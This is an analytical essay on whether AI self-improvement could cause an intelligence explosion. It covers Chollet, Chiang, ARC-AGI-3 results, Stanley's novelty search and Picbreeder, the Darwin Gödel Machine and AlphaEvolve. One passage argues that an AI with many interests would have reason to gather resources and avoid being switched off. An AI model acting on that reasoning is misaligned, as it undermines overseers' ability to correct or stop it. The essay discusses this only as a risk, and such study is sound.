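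Chollet seems right that human ability lies largely in our books and tools, but wrong that this makes an intelligence explosion implausible. Language models have learned from the books and use the tools, so they don't begin as a clever mind alone in the jungle. His argument counts against the old picture of one isolated program that redesigns itself, but much less against millions of copies working inside a company with everybody's software at hand. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) makes this distinction in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*. He agrees that intelligence alone seldom brings people great influence, but he thinks scientific discovery would speed up if we could simulate even average people in greater numbers and at higher speed.

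Finally, Chollet says we don't need to speculate about self-improving systems because they are all around us. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to acquire more armies, and science gives scientists better instruments. He argues that none of these explodes, because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. He describes progress in science as roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort. He has since put the point more mildly in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, saying that people can certainly accelerate any problem-solving process, and that self-improvement is real but typically runs into bottlenecks.

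Yudkowsky finds the general claim that bottlenecks keep progress linear absurd, because the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time. People look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers stayed ordinary, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which is still a lot. He broadly accepts that science has recently advanced at a linear pace, but blames human bureaucracies.

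The example of the economy refutes the claim that feedback loops can't produce exponential growth. It doesn't show that an explosion will happen, because an economy that grows by 3 per cent every year is growing exponentially without its growth rate rising. And if the trouble is that discoveries get harder to find, getting rid of bureaucrats would help only once. Chollet's argument about the growing difficulty of discovery holds up best of those in his essay, because it doesn't depend on any view about the nature of intelligence. It amounts to a bet that the returns ratio is below 1, which could be settled by measuring how fast ideas get harder to find.

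### A compiler that compiles itself

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *The New Yorker* on 31 March 2021. *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, by Olsen, describes how he examined the assumptions behind programs that design ever better versions of themselves. Like Chollet, Chiang thinks that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, not individuals. De Vries mostly agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*.

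Chiang's example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose a programmer designs a new compiler that produces very fast programs, but has only an old compiler that produces slow ones to translate it with. The new compiler will then produce fast programs but run slowly itself. The programmer can fix this by having the new compiler translate its own source code. The result is the same compiler, but faster, so in a sense the program has improved itself. But repeating the step produces an identical compiler. Any further improvement requires someone to write better source code.

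The blogger cowtrix likes the analogy but draws a different conclusion in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*. A person with an IQ of 300 might not be able to produce one with an IQ of 350, but producing one with an IQ of 301 sounds easier, and fifty such steps would reach 350. People have also made neural networks much more capable by adding computing power, without understanding what goes on inside them.

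That reply is incomplete, because small steps add up only if they don't keep shrinking. The example itself is also weaker than it looks, because compiling a program doesn't change its design, and nothing in Chiang's loop searches for a better compiler. AI research is a search for better designs. An AI that proposes a new training method, tests it and keeps it if it works is doing what the programmer did when writing the source code. Chiang does show that working on oneself is not enough and that each round has to contain a new discovery.

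### From a single game to games without instructions

When Togelius and Stanley spoke in 2022, the sceptics had good evidence from game-playing AI. Researchers usually trained these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and adjusts itself towards whatever led to a higher score. If the agent always practises on the same levels, it can learn what to do at each point of those levels without learning how to play. Then, when someone moves a few platforms, it runs off the edge. Researchers call this overfitting. In his July 2022 statement, Togelius proposed to remedy it by training varied agents on a great many games, with many versions of each, and having programs generate new ones suited to what the agents still needed to learn.

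That evidence is now out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, has finished *Pokémon FireRed* and proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games that tests whether AI can discover unwritten rules by exploring, and sees some creative intuition in Anthropic's model Fable. The fullest record comes from a test built by Chollet's own organisation.

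Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a chess program may have enormous skill and no intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it is limited to human skills. It also provides a scale on which AI systems can rise, even though Chollet is the best-known critic of general intelligence.

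ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. To score 100 per cent, a system must complete every level in no more actions than a human baseline set by first-time players. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games and that frontier models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores up to July, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives those that the organisers released on 4 December.

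| Best or selected models, 2026 | ARC Prize's own setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the setup, or harness, which is the program around the model. That is partly right, because the same model can gain 30 points or more from a better memory. But the model also matters, because scores on the standard setup, which is the same for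 every company, still range from 49.8 to 81.2 per cent.

This is good evidence for Chollet's old claim that much of intelligence lies in tools, but it doesn't support his conclusion about explosions. Without changing the models' weights, Zeng and colleagues wrote a harness in which a model describes each game as a working program, checks that program against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan. They scored 99 per cent on the public games in July. A harness is software, so AI systems that can write software can improve this part of their own ability without new training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard from an open model running offline on one graphics card for nine hours, and attributes such results to many complementary choices rather than a single trick. Hanson said much the same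 about tools in general.

The scores also show that one system can learn many unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, which an agent that had only memorised its training levels could not do.

But the scale stops at the human baseline, so it can't show whether ability can rise far beyond ours. It counts actions in the game but not the vast amount of text and computation used to train the model. The games wait for the player to move, which makes them a poor guide to fast video games. Every game also has a solution built in by its designer, unlike most research problems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) calls the results impressive but says the key question is how robust Astra's models of these little worlds are, and he expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended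 tasks in the real world.

The scores also don't prove that intelligence is a single quantity. In July, a model that had settled a famous conjecture scored under 8 per cent on puzzles that people can solve. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect such unevenness from a non-human mind. On that account, a system can make silly mistakes and still have outstanding general intelligence, or do brilliantly on one kind of task without having broad abilities. Togelius was right about the unevenness, but it may be less of an obstacle than he thought, since OpenAI's next major model closed most of this particular gap by early September.

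### The skills that AI research uses

Someone could accept everything Togelius says about intelligence and still expect an explosion. AI research requires only some of the abilities that people and animals have: finding a promising question, thinking of a method, writing code, running experiments and understanding the results. If AI systems get better at these things, and the improvements help them get better still, AI research accelerates whether or not we call these skills intelligence. This is Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence, applied to a short list of abilities. Togelius once imagined the smartest person he could think of with ten times the speed and ten times the memory. He said that such a person couldn't take over the world but would "probably be a very good programmer", and programming is one of the skills an explosion in AI research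 would need.

The skills do have to improve together, because the one that improves most slowly will limit overall progress. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that already covers all the skills to some extent. It comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. Combining the skills in one system doesn't show that they improve at the same speed. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models are getting substantially better at every narrow task in building a leading model, but predicts that friction will prevent a runaway, since adding more agents brings more repetition and more loss.

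The same model uses all of these skills, so a better model is likely to be better at each. But training works best on problems whose solutions can be checked, and it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. ARC Prize plans to release its first test of inventing new ideas only in early 2027. Choosing questions is therefore the skill most likely to lag, and Stanley considers it the one that great discoveries depend on.

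## Stanley's case that great discoveries cannot be aimed at

Stanley thinks aiming at an objective works for modest goals but fails for ambitious ones, because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal usually don't look like progress towards it. His evidence comes mainly from two sets of experiments, one with simulated robots in mazes and one with a website where people bred pictures. Machine Learning Street Talk listed the maze paper among the references for his conversation with Togelius.

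### How an objective can mislead a search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers straight out doesn't work. They have to move further in first, which looks like a step backwards. A program that scored attempts by how far the fingers had come out would discard every attempt that began this way.

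Researchers call such a problem deceptive. The usual remedies keep the score and add variety, for example by making similar candidates compete mainly with one another. Another remedy is to set a series of easier goals, but this requires knowing the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley expect deception to get worse as goals get more ambitious, because it becomes harder to write a score that rewards the right intermediate steps.

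Novelty search rewards behavior that differs from what came before, rather than progress toward a goal. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. Scoring by distance rewards the robot that falls furthest forward, but falling further doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has used up the simple ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

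The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Describe what each candidate did in a few numbers. In the mazes, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot ended up.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier finds. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them: ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on.
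3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive permanently.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce, with small random changes, and start again.

If k is 3 and the nearest earlier behaviours are 4, 5 and 9 units away, the candidate's novelty is 6. Because of the archive, a candidate that returns to an old place gets a low novelty score. The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it can stop.

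Neural networks controlled the robots, and Stanley's method NEAT evolved the networks. NEAT begins with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the search tries simple behaviours before complicated ones. Without an order like this, a search for novelty could try pointless variations forever.

### The maze runs

Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a version of the same program that used the same settings but rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. The medium maze had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. As a control on both mazes, a third version chose parents at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

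| Maze | Novelty search | Aiming at the goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, aiming at the goal was no better than choosing at random. On the medium maze it always worked, but took about three times as many attempts as novelty search. Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder problem, the two-legged robot. Over 50 runs of each method, walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 simulated seconds, while walkers from runs that rewarded distance covered 2.9 metres.

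The last row of the table shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. With two of them gone, a robot could wander into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel but did not help the search solve the maze. The results also depended on how behaviour was described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it could not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the right path at the same distance. They warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than aiming, and suggest using an objective to refine the approximate solutions that novelty search finds.

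Anyone who could see the whole hard maze could fix the goal-directed search by measuring distance along the corridors instead of straight through the walls. The search failed because its score didn't take the route into account. The mazes therefore show that a goal can mislead a search when nobody knows which steps lead to it. They don't show whether great discoveries are always like this, and Stanley's best evidence on that question comes from the pictures.

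### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let people breed pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. The site showed a user 15 pictures, the user picked one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm made 15 new ones by altering the parents' networks. Users could publish a picture they liked, and anyone could continue breeding from it.

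After three years, users of the Picbreeder site had published more than 7,500 pictures, according to *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). About 88 per cent of them branched from another published picture. A user typically put about 20 generations of breeding into a picture, but the average picture had about 150 generations behind it, because it built on nearly ten earlier published ones. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports that the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users by its seventh year.

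Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs. Picbreeder's users still found faces, fish, a car, a butterfly and a skull, although the site as a whole had no target. Their ratings only partly predicted which pictures would lead to other good ones. Highly rated pictures had about four times as many highly rated children as the average picture, but most highly rated pictures had parents that were not highly rated. Keeping only the highly rated pictures would therefore have removed many of their ancestors.

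Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to recreate six of the pictures by aiming at them. They used the same software and the same kind of network, but replaced the human user with a formula that compared each candidate with the target, point by point. They made 20 attempts at each target and ran each one for up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

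| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Attempts that reached it by aiming | Average generations when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these pictures because they liked them, but a formula that rewards resemblance to a skull discards them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would do even worse, because it would penalise these ancestors more heavily. They also checked that the formula could guide a search. When they supplied the right network structure for the Simple picture, so that the search had to find only the strengths of its five connections, 19 of 20 attempts succeeded.

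The figure of 74 generations understates the effort that went into Picbreeder, because it counts only the branch that ended in the Skull, and most users were working on other branches. By August 2010 users had made over 155,000 selections, which means they had looked through roughly two million pictures. A single failed attempt at the Skull looked through 4.5 million, so the two efforts were similar in size. Picbreeder's users found thousands of pictures they wanted to publish, while the aimed search never produced a skull.

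But nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed a skull. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again is virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating. This is evidence that aiming is itself a problem, and not just replacing a person with a formula. It also means that open-ended search is a good way to find something worth having but a poor way to get one particular thing. An intelligence explosion could come from any discoveries that make AI better at AI research, as long as there are enough of them, and there may be very many to find.

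### A superintelligence without foresight

Three months before recording his conversation with Togelius, Stanley argued in *Evolution, Intelligence, and Open-Endedness* (2021) that human intelligence is itself open-ended and that groundbreaking progress in AI requires grappling with this. In 2024 he applied the idea to superintelligence in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who thinks advanced AI could well destroy humanity.

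Stanley told Shapira that only evolution and civilisation are open-ended on a grand scale. He regards survival and reproduction as a constraint that every later organism has to meet, rather than as evolution's objective, because the first cell already managed both. Early flatworms had bodies with matching left and right sides, which he considers a crucial step towards intelligence, but an IQ test for flatworms would have shown no progress.

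He expects a superintelligence to be open-ended as well, since creativity is what most distinguishes human intelligence. It would explore its interests instead of organising itself around a goal. It would form better hypotheses than people do but would still have to test them, and it would find new technologies one stepping stone after another. He said that "we cannot foresee the tech tree", the branching order in which technologies make others possible.

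Stanley says that people who set out to build a computer in 1844, about a century before the electronic computer ENIAC, would have failed. ENIAC needed vacuum tubes, which came from people following their curiosity about electricity, and nobody aiming at a computer would have thought of working on them. Shapira replied that those people lacked only intelligence. He believes that a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped vacuum tubes and built a modern electronic computer at the first attempt. Stanley answered that omnipotence is "not on the table", even for a superintelligence.

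Charles Babbage did aim at a computer around that time. In the 1830s he designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer. He foresaw much of what a computer would do without knowing anything about vacuum tubes, which counts against the strongest version of Stanley's claim. But he never completed the machine, so his foresight didn't produce even a working mechanical computer.

Stanley accepts that something could be intelligent enough to dominate us as we dominate monkeys, but he doesn't think it would do so by being better at reaching goals. When Shapira asked whether people are already near the limit of that ability, Stanley said we might be, but that he didn't know.

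He told Shapira that "open-endedness is a different kind of danger", and he worries that people who picture a machine with one fixed goal will prepare the wrong defences. Some things are both interesting and dangerous. He wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe, but he said it was above zero and a big part of why he had stopped doing machine learning research. He tentatively proposed requiring human permission for very large decisions, such as spending half of the available resources on a giant particle accelerator. The concern predates 2024, as Super Data Science's 2022 interview *Open-Ended A.I* had a segment on how to stop open-ended algorithms from doing something dangerous.

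Stanley thinks that a superintelligence with many interests would avoid extreme measures, such as enslaving humanity to reach Pluto, because pursuing one interest that far would mean neglecting the rest. But almost any interest is easier to pursue with more resources, and a machine that has been switched off can't pursue any of them. A system with many interests would therefore have as much reason to gather resources and keep running as a system with one goal.

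### Foreseeing, skipping and hurrying

Stanley's argument could support three different conclusions about the distant steps in AI research: that nobody can foresee them, that nobody can skip them, or that nobody can take them quickly.

Stanley makes a good case that great discoveries cannot be foreseen. Nobody who saw the dish on Picbreeder could have predicted that it would lead to the Skull. But Stanley allows that people can see which steps lead to a discovery once they are very close to it, and how close they need to be may depend on how well they understand the subject. An AI that could see three steps ahead where we see one still couldn't see thirty steps ahead, but it could safely set itself more ambitious goals than we can.

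Whether an AI could skip steps is less clear. Some steps have alternatives, and perhaps another kind of switch could have replaced the vacuum tube. Other steps supply facts that people can only learn by observation, such as how a new material behaves. Shapira is right about the early 1800s only if everything needed to design a modern computer followed from what people had already observed by then, and he gave no reason to believe that it did. Stanley's experiments don't settle the matter either. They show that a search that starts with no knowledge has to go through intermediate steps, but a knowledgeable designer might still be able to skip some of them.

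Progress can still accelerate into an intelligence explosion even if nobody can foresee or skip a single step. Suppose a very advanced AI lies 100 discoveries away, and each discovery is unimaginable until the one before it has been made. If each takes a year, the whole series takes a century. But suppose the first takes a year and each discovery improves the AI researchers enough that the next takes 5 per cent less time. All 100 then take just under twenty years, and the last takes about two days.

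So Stanley's argument rules out an explosion only if something also keeps the steps slow. Testing could slow them, since he insists that even a superintelligence must test its hypotheses. But in AI research a test is usually a computation, which may take minutes or months, while learning about vacuum tubes meant building things out of glass and metal. Waste could also slow the steps, because researchers who can't tell which discoveries will matter have to keep many that lead nowhere, and so need more attempts for each success. Copies of an AI could make many of these attempts at the same time, as Picbreeder's users did, but they couldn't work in parallel on discoveries that each depend on the last.

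AI systems might also be bad at taking the next step, however much time they had. Stanley helped develop a hypothesis about why this might be true of systems trained in the usual way.

### The same skull, drawn differently

A neural network can give all the right answers and still have a muddled internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network represents one idea as several disconnected pieces, such as one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. In the opposite case, a unified factored representation, the network represents each idea once and keeps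 separate ideas apart. The difference is similar to that between spaghetti code and clean code.

According to the hypothesis, training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce the muddled kind. To illustrate this, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder Skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random connection strengths, to reproduce the Skull by gradient descent, the standard method of making many small adjustments that reduce the error. The two networks' pictures look the same.

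Each network draws only one picture, so the researchers could also draw every neuron's response and see how the picture forms. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final output, after twelve layers that look like patchwork. When the researchers varied individual connections in the Picbreeder network, one changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, but the result still looked like a skull. In the copy, every connection they varied produced a meaningless distortion.

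The experiment also qualifies the failures of 2011 by showing that aiming at a target can work after someone else has discovered it. Gradient descent reached the Skull with the Skull as its target, without needing a crescent or a dish as intermediate steps. But it had the finished image to copy, and it failed when Kumar and colleagues ran it on the original network, before they had rearranged that network into layers.

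If large models resemble the copy, they should do well on subjects people have written a great deal about and poorly at the borders of knowledge, where they must extend a general principle to a case nobody has described. Kumar and colleagues argue that this would hurt creativity in particular. For example, the iPhone combined many of the regularities of phones and computers into something new, which would have been hard for anyone with a muddled idea of either. Learning would suffer too, because a better way of doing arithmetic learned in calculus wouldn't carry over to physics. Millions of AI researchers with this weakness would add a lot of research labour but might find few new stepping stones.

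The Skull is weak evidence for that conclusion. The copy learned from a single picture, while a language model learns from an enormous range of text, which gives training far more opportunity to favour one method that works everywhere. The comparison also changes two things at once. Picbreeder had no fixed target, and it grew its network bit by bit, whereas the copy started at full size and learned by gradient descent. The 2011 experiments better isolate the effect of an objective because they used the same algorithm with and without one. When Woolley and Stanley did manage to reach a simple picture by aiming for it, the resulting network had two to four times as much structure as the original. That supports the idea that objectives produce messier networks, at least when the networks are small and evolved. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks,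 or that gradient descent must always produce a muddled one.

The paper's first example from language models is an old one. GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine in all three trials. The paper grants that such mistakes can vanish as models get larger, but replies that the muddle inside may remain, since the copied Skull also looks perfect from outside. That is a fair point, but it means correct answers to familiar questions can't count against the hypothesis. New discoveries are a better test, because the damage should be worst at the borders of knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture shows that such a muddle, if it exists, doesn't prevent a model from solving a hard problem that people have already posed. The muddle could still make models worse at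 noticing a promising problem nobody has posed yet.

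## The case that open-ended search would drive self-improvement

Jeff Clune and other researchers who share Stanley's view of discovery think AI could improve itself through a search that keeps the stepping stones a goal-directed search discards. Since 2025, several groups have built programs that rewrite AI agents or the code that trains models, and these provide some experimental evidence about the idea.

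### AI that generates AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes two routes to general AI. On what he calls the manual route, researchers invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one and then have to fit them together. On the other route, they write an AI-generating algorithm, which learns by itself how to produce general AI. Clune gives such an algorithm three "pillars":

- It searches for better architectures for neural networks.
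- It searches for better learning algorithms.
- It generates environments in which the networks can learn.

The third pillar could make the search open-ended, because the algorithm can set new problems whenever its learners have mastered the old ones. Clune's precedent is biological evolution, a simple algorithm that produced human intelligence. Evolution shows that this route can work, but it had a whole planet and billions of years, so it doesn't show that anyone could gather enough resources to repeat it. Clune claims only that either route could reach general AI first.

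In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune defends the work of his start-up, Recursive Superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, and that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway. The company says it aims to build it while prioritizing safety, partly by using open-ended algorithms to find faults in advanced models. Clune's belief that self-improving AI is inevitable explains why he works on it, but it isn't evidence that the company's method will work.

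### Must a superhuman AI be open-ended?

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) make a stronger claim than Clune's. A superhuman AI would, by definition, do a wide range of things better than any person. People accumulate knowledge and technology through an open-ended process of inventing ideas, testing them and building on the results, so a superhuman AI would have to be able to do that too. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model could learn this from a fixed collection of text, because people seldom record in full how they arrived at a discovery. They recommend that models collect their own data by forming and testing hypotheses.

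Their definition of open-endedness involves a system that produces a series of artefacts and an observer who tries to predict them. An artefact can be anything from a picture to a strategy for a game. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
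- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the series makes any later artefact easier to predict.

Suppose a program keeps designing new aircraft and an engineering student studies them in order. After studying ten designs, she finds the fiftieth harder to predict than the twentieth. After studying forty, she can predict the fiftieth better than she could after ten. If both patterns continue, the program is open-ended for her. It isn't open-ended for a mouse, which learns nothing from the designs, or for an alien who already knows everything about aircraft.

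A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that every dot is random, tomorrow's picture is as unpredictable as today's. If it instead keeps switching to a random new channel, it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The definition also admits some very dull systems. One example is a counter that starts at zero and goes up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin. The best prediction of any later value is the current one, and the expected squared error equals the number of tosses in between. After ten tosses, this error is 10 for the 20th value and 40 for the 50th. After forty tosses, the error for the 50th has fallen to 10. The counter meets both conditions forever without producing anything worth having. Hughes and colleagues leave interestingness to the observer's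 measure of error, which covers the features the observer considers useful to learn about. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what is worth learning.

Their own examples show that a system can be open-ended in this sense and still have an objective. They count AlphaGo, the Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, yet it was trained only to win. The argument therefore supports the claim that a superhuman AI would make endless discoveries, but not Stanley's claim that such discoveries require a search without a goal. It also describes what the finished AI could do without explaining how anyone would build it.

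In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected gains from training ever larger models on existing data to level off soon. Developers have since relied heavily on training models on problems with checkable solutions. This fits the advice to let models learn from their own attempts, though such training has the clear objective of reaching a correct answer.

Language models make the proposal more practical than it was in 2019. Random changes to a program nearly always break it, but a language model can propose changes that make sense. Hughes and colleagues add that models trained on human writing have absorbed much of what people find interesting. They hope this will help open-ended programs keep going longer than earlier ones, which ran out of new things to find.

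### From proofs to tests

A program that changes itself risks breaking the ability it needs to make the next change. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed avoiding this with a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a formal goal, called a utility function, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. *2006* (2007) describes a part called the proof searcher, which goes through pairs consisting of a program and a proof. When it finds a valid proof that running the program would increase utility, the machine runs the program, which rewrites the machine. The proof must also show that changing now is better than continuing to look for a different change. In theory, therefore, the machine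 never stops at a poor local optimum while its axioms allow it to prove that further searching would yield more utility.

Proving in advance that a change will improve an AI agent is infeasible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. This seemingly useful tool can help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained. Instead of requiring a proof, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then measures how well the new agent does.

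An experiment measures only the immediate effect of a change, whereas a proof would also account for its later effects. A change may lower the score now but make a much better agent possible later, just as blobs in Picbreeder led to the Skull. The system therefore keeps an archive of earlier agents from which it can start again.

Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it. The model never changes. In the runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

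1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task on which the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks. If the agent passes this stage, it gets fifty more, and the best agents get a longer test.
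5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to s · h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n). In these formulas, a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of them and has no working children gets 0.047, so the two have nearly the same chance. As an agent produces more working children, the search gradually shifts toward other agents.

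### What the archive contributed

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, to retry when a solution changed only tests, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

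Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification, the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
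| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. But that version is a weak baseline, because it continues from the latest working agent, however bad, while ordinary hill-climbing would go back to the best one. The last row of the table gives the results for hill-climbing from the best agent. The full system still did better, by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is larger than the usual variation between its runs. This supports Stanley's point about stepping stones, though hill-climbing alone achieved roughly two thirds of the gain.

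Some of the full system's lead may come from extra spending. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without the archive and the one without self-modification.

The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. The best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, while the first agent solved only 19.0 per cent with that model. But the Polyglot run used o3-mini, and moving its best agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Many of that run's improvements may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini. The SWE-bench gains also only brought the agent to about the level of the best human-built open-source agent, which scored 51.0 per cent on the same tasks.

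The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed objective, a benchmark score, although its makers call its exploration open-ended. The score is used to help choose which agents have descendants. The system therefore tests the value of keeping stepping stones, but not of searching without a goal. Zhang and colleagues say a truly open-ended version would change its tasks as the agents improved.

### Improving the code that trains models

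AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models, has improved the training of Gemini itself, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its underlying model. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made an important kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chips, 23 per cent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used kernel by as much as 32.5 per cent. According to Google Cloud, its better way of scheduling tasks in data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide.

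For each problem given to AlphaEvolve, people supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidate programs. Language models then propose changes to the program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system returns the top-ranked working programs to a database and uses them to prompt further changes. The system keeps the database varied, for example by letting separate groups of programs evolve side by side, but the evaluator still sets the direction of the search.

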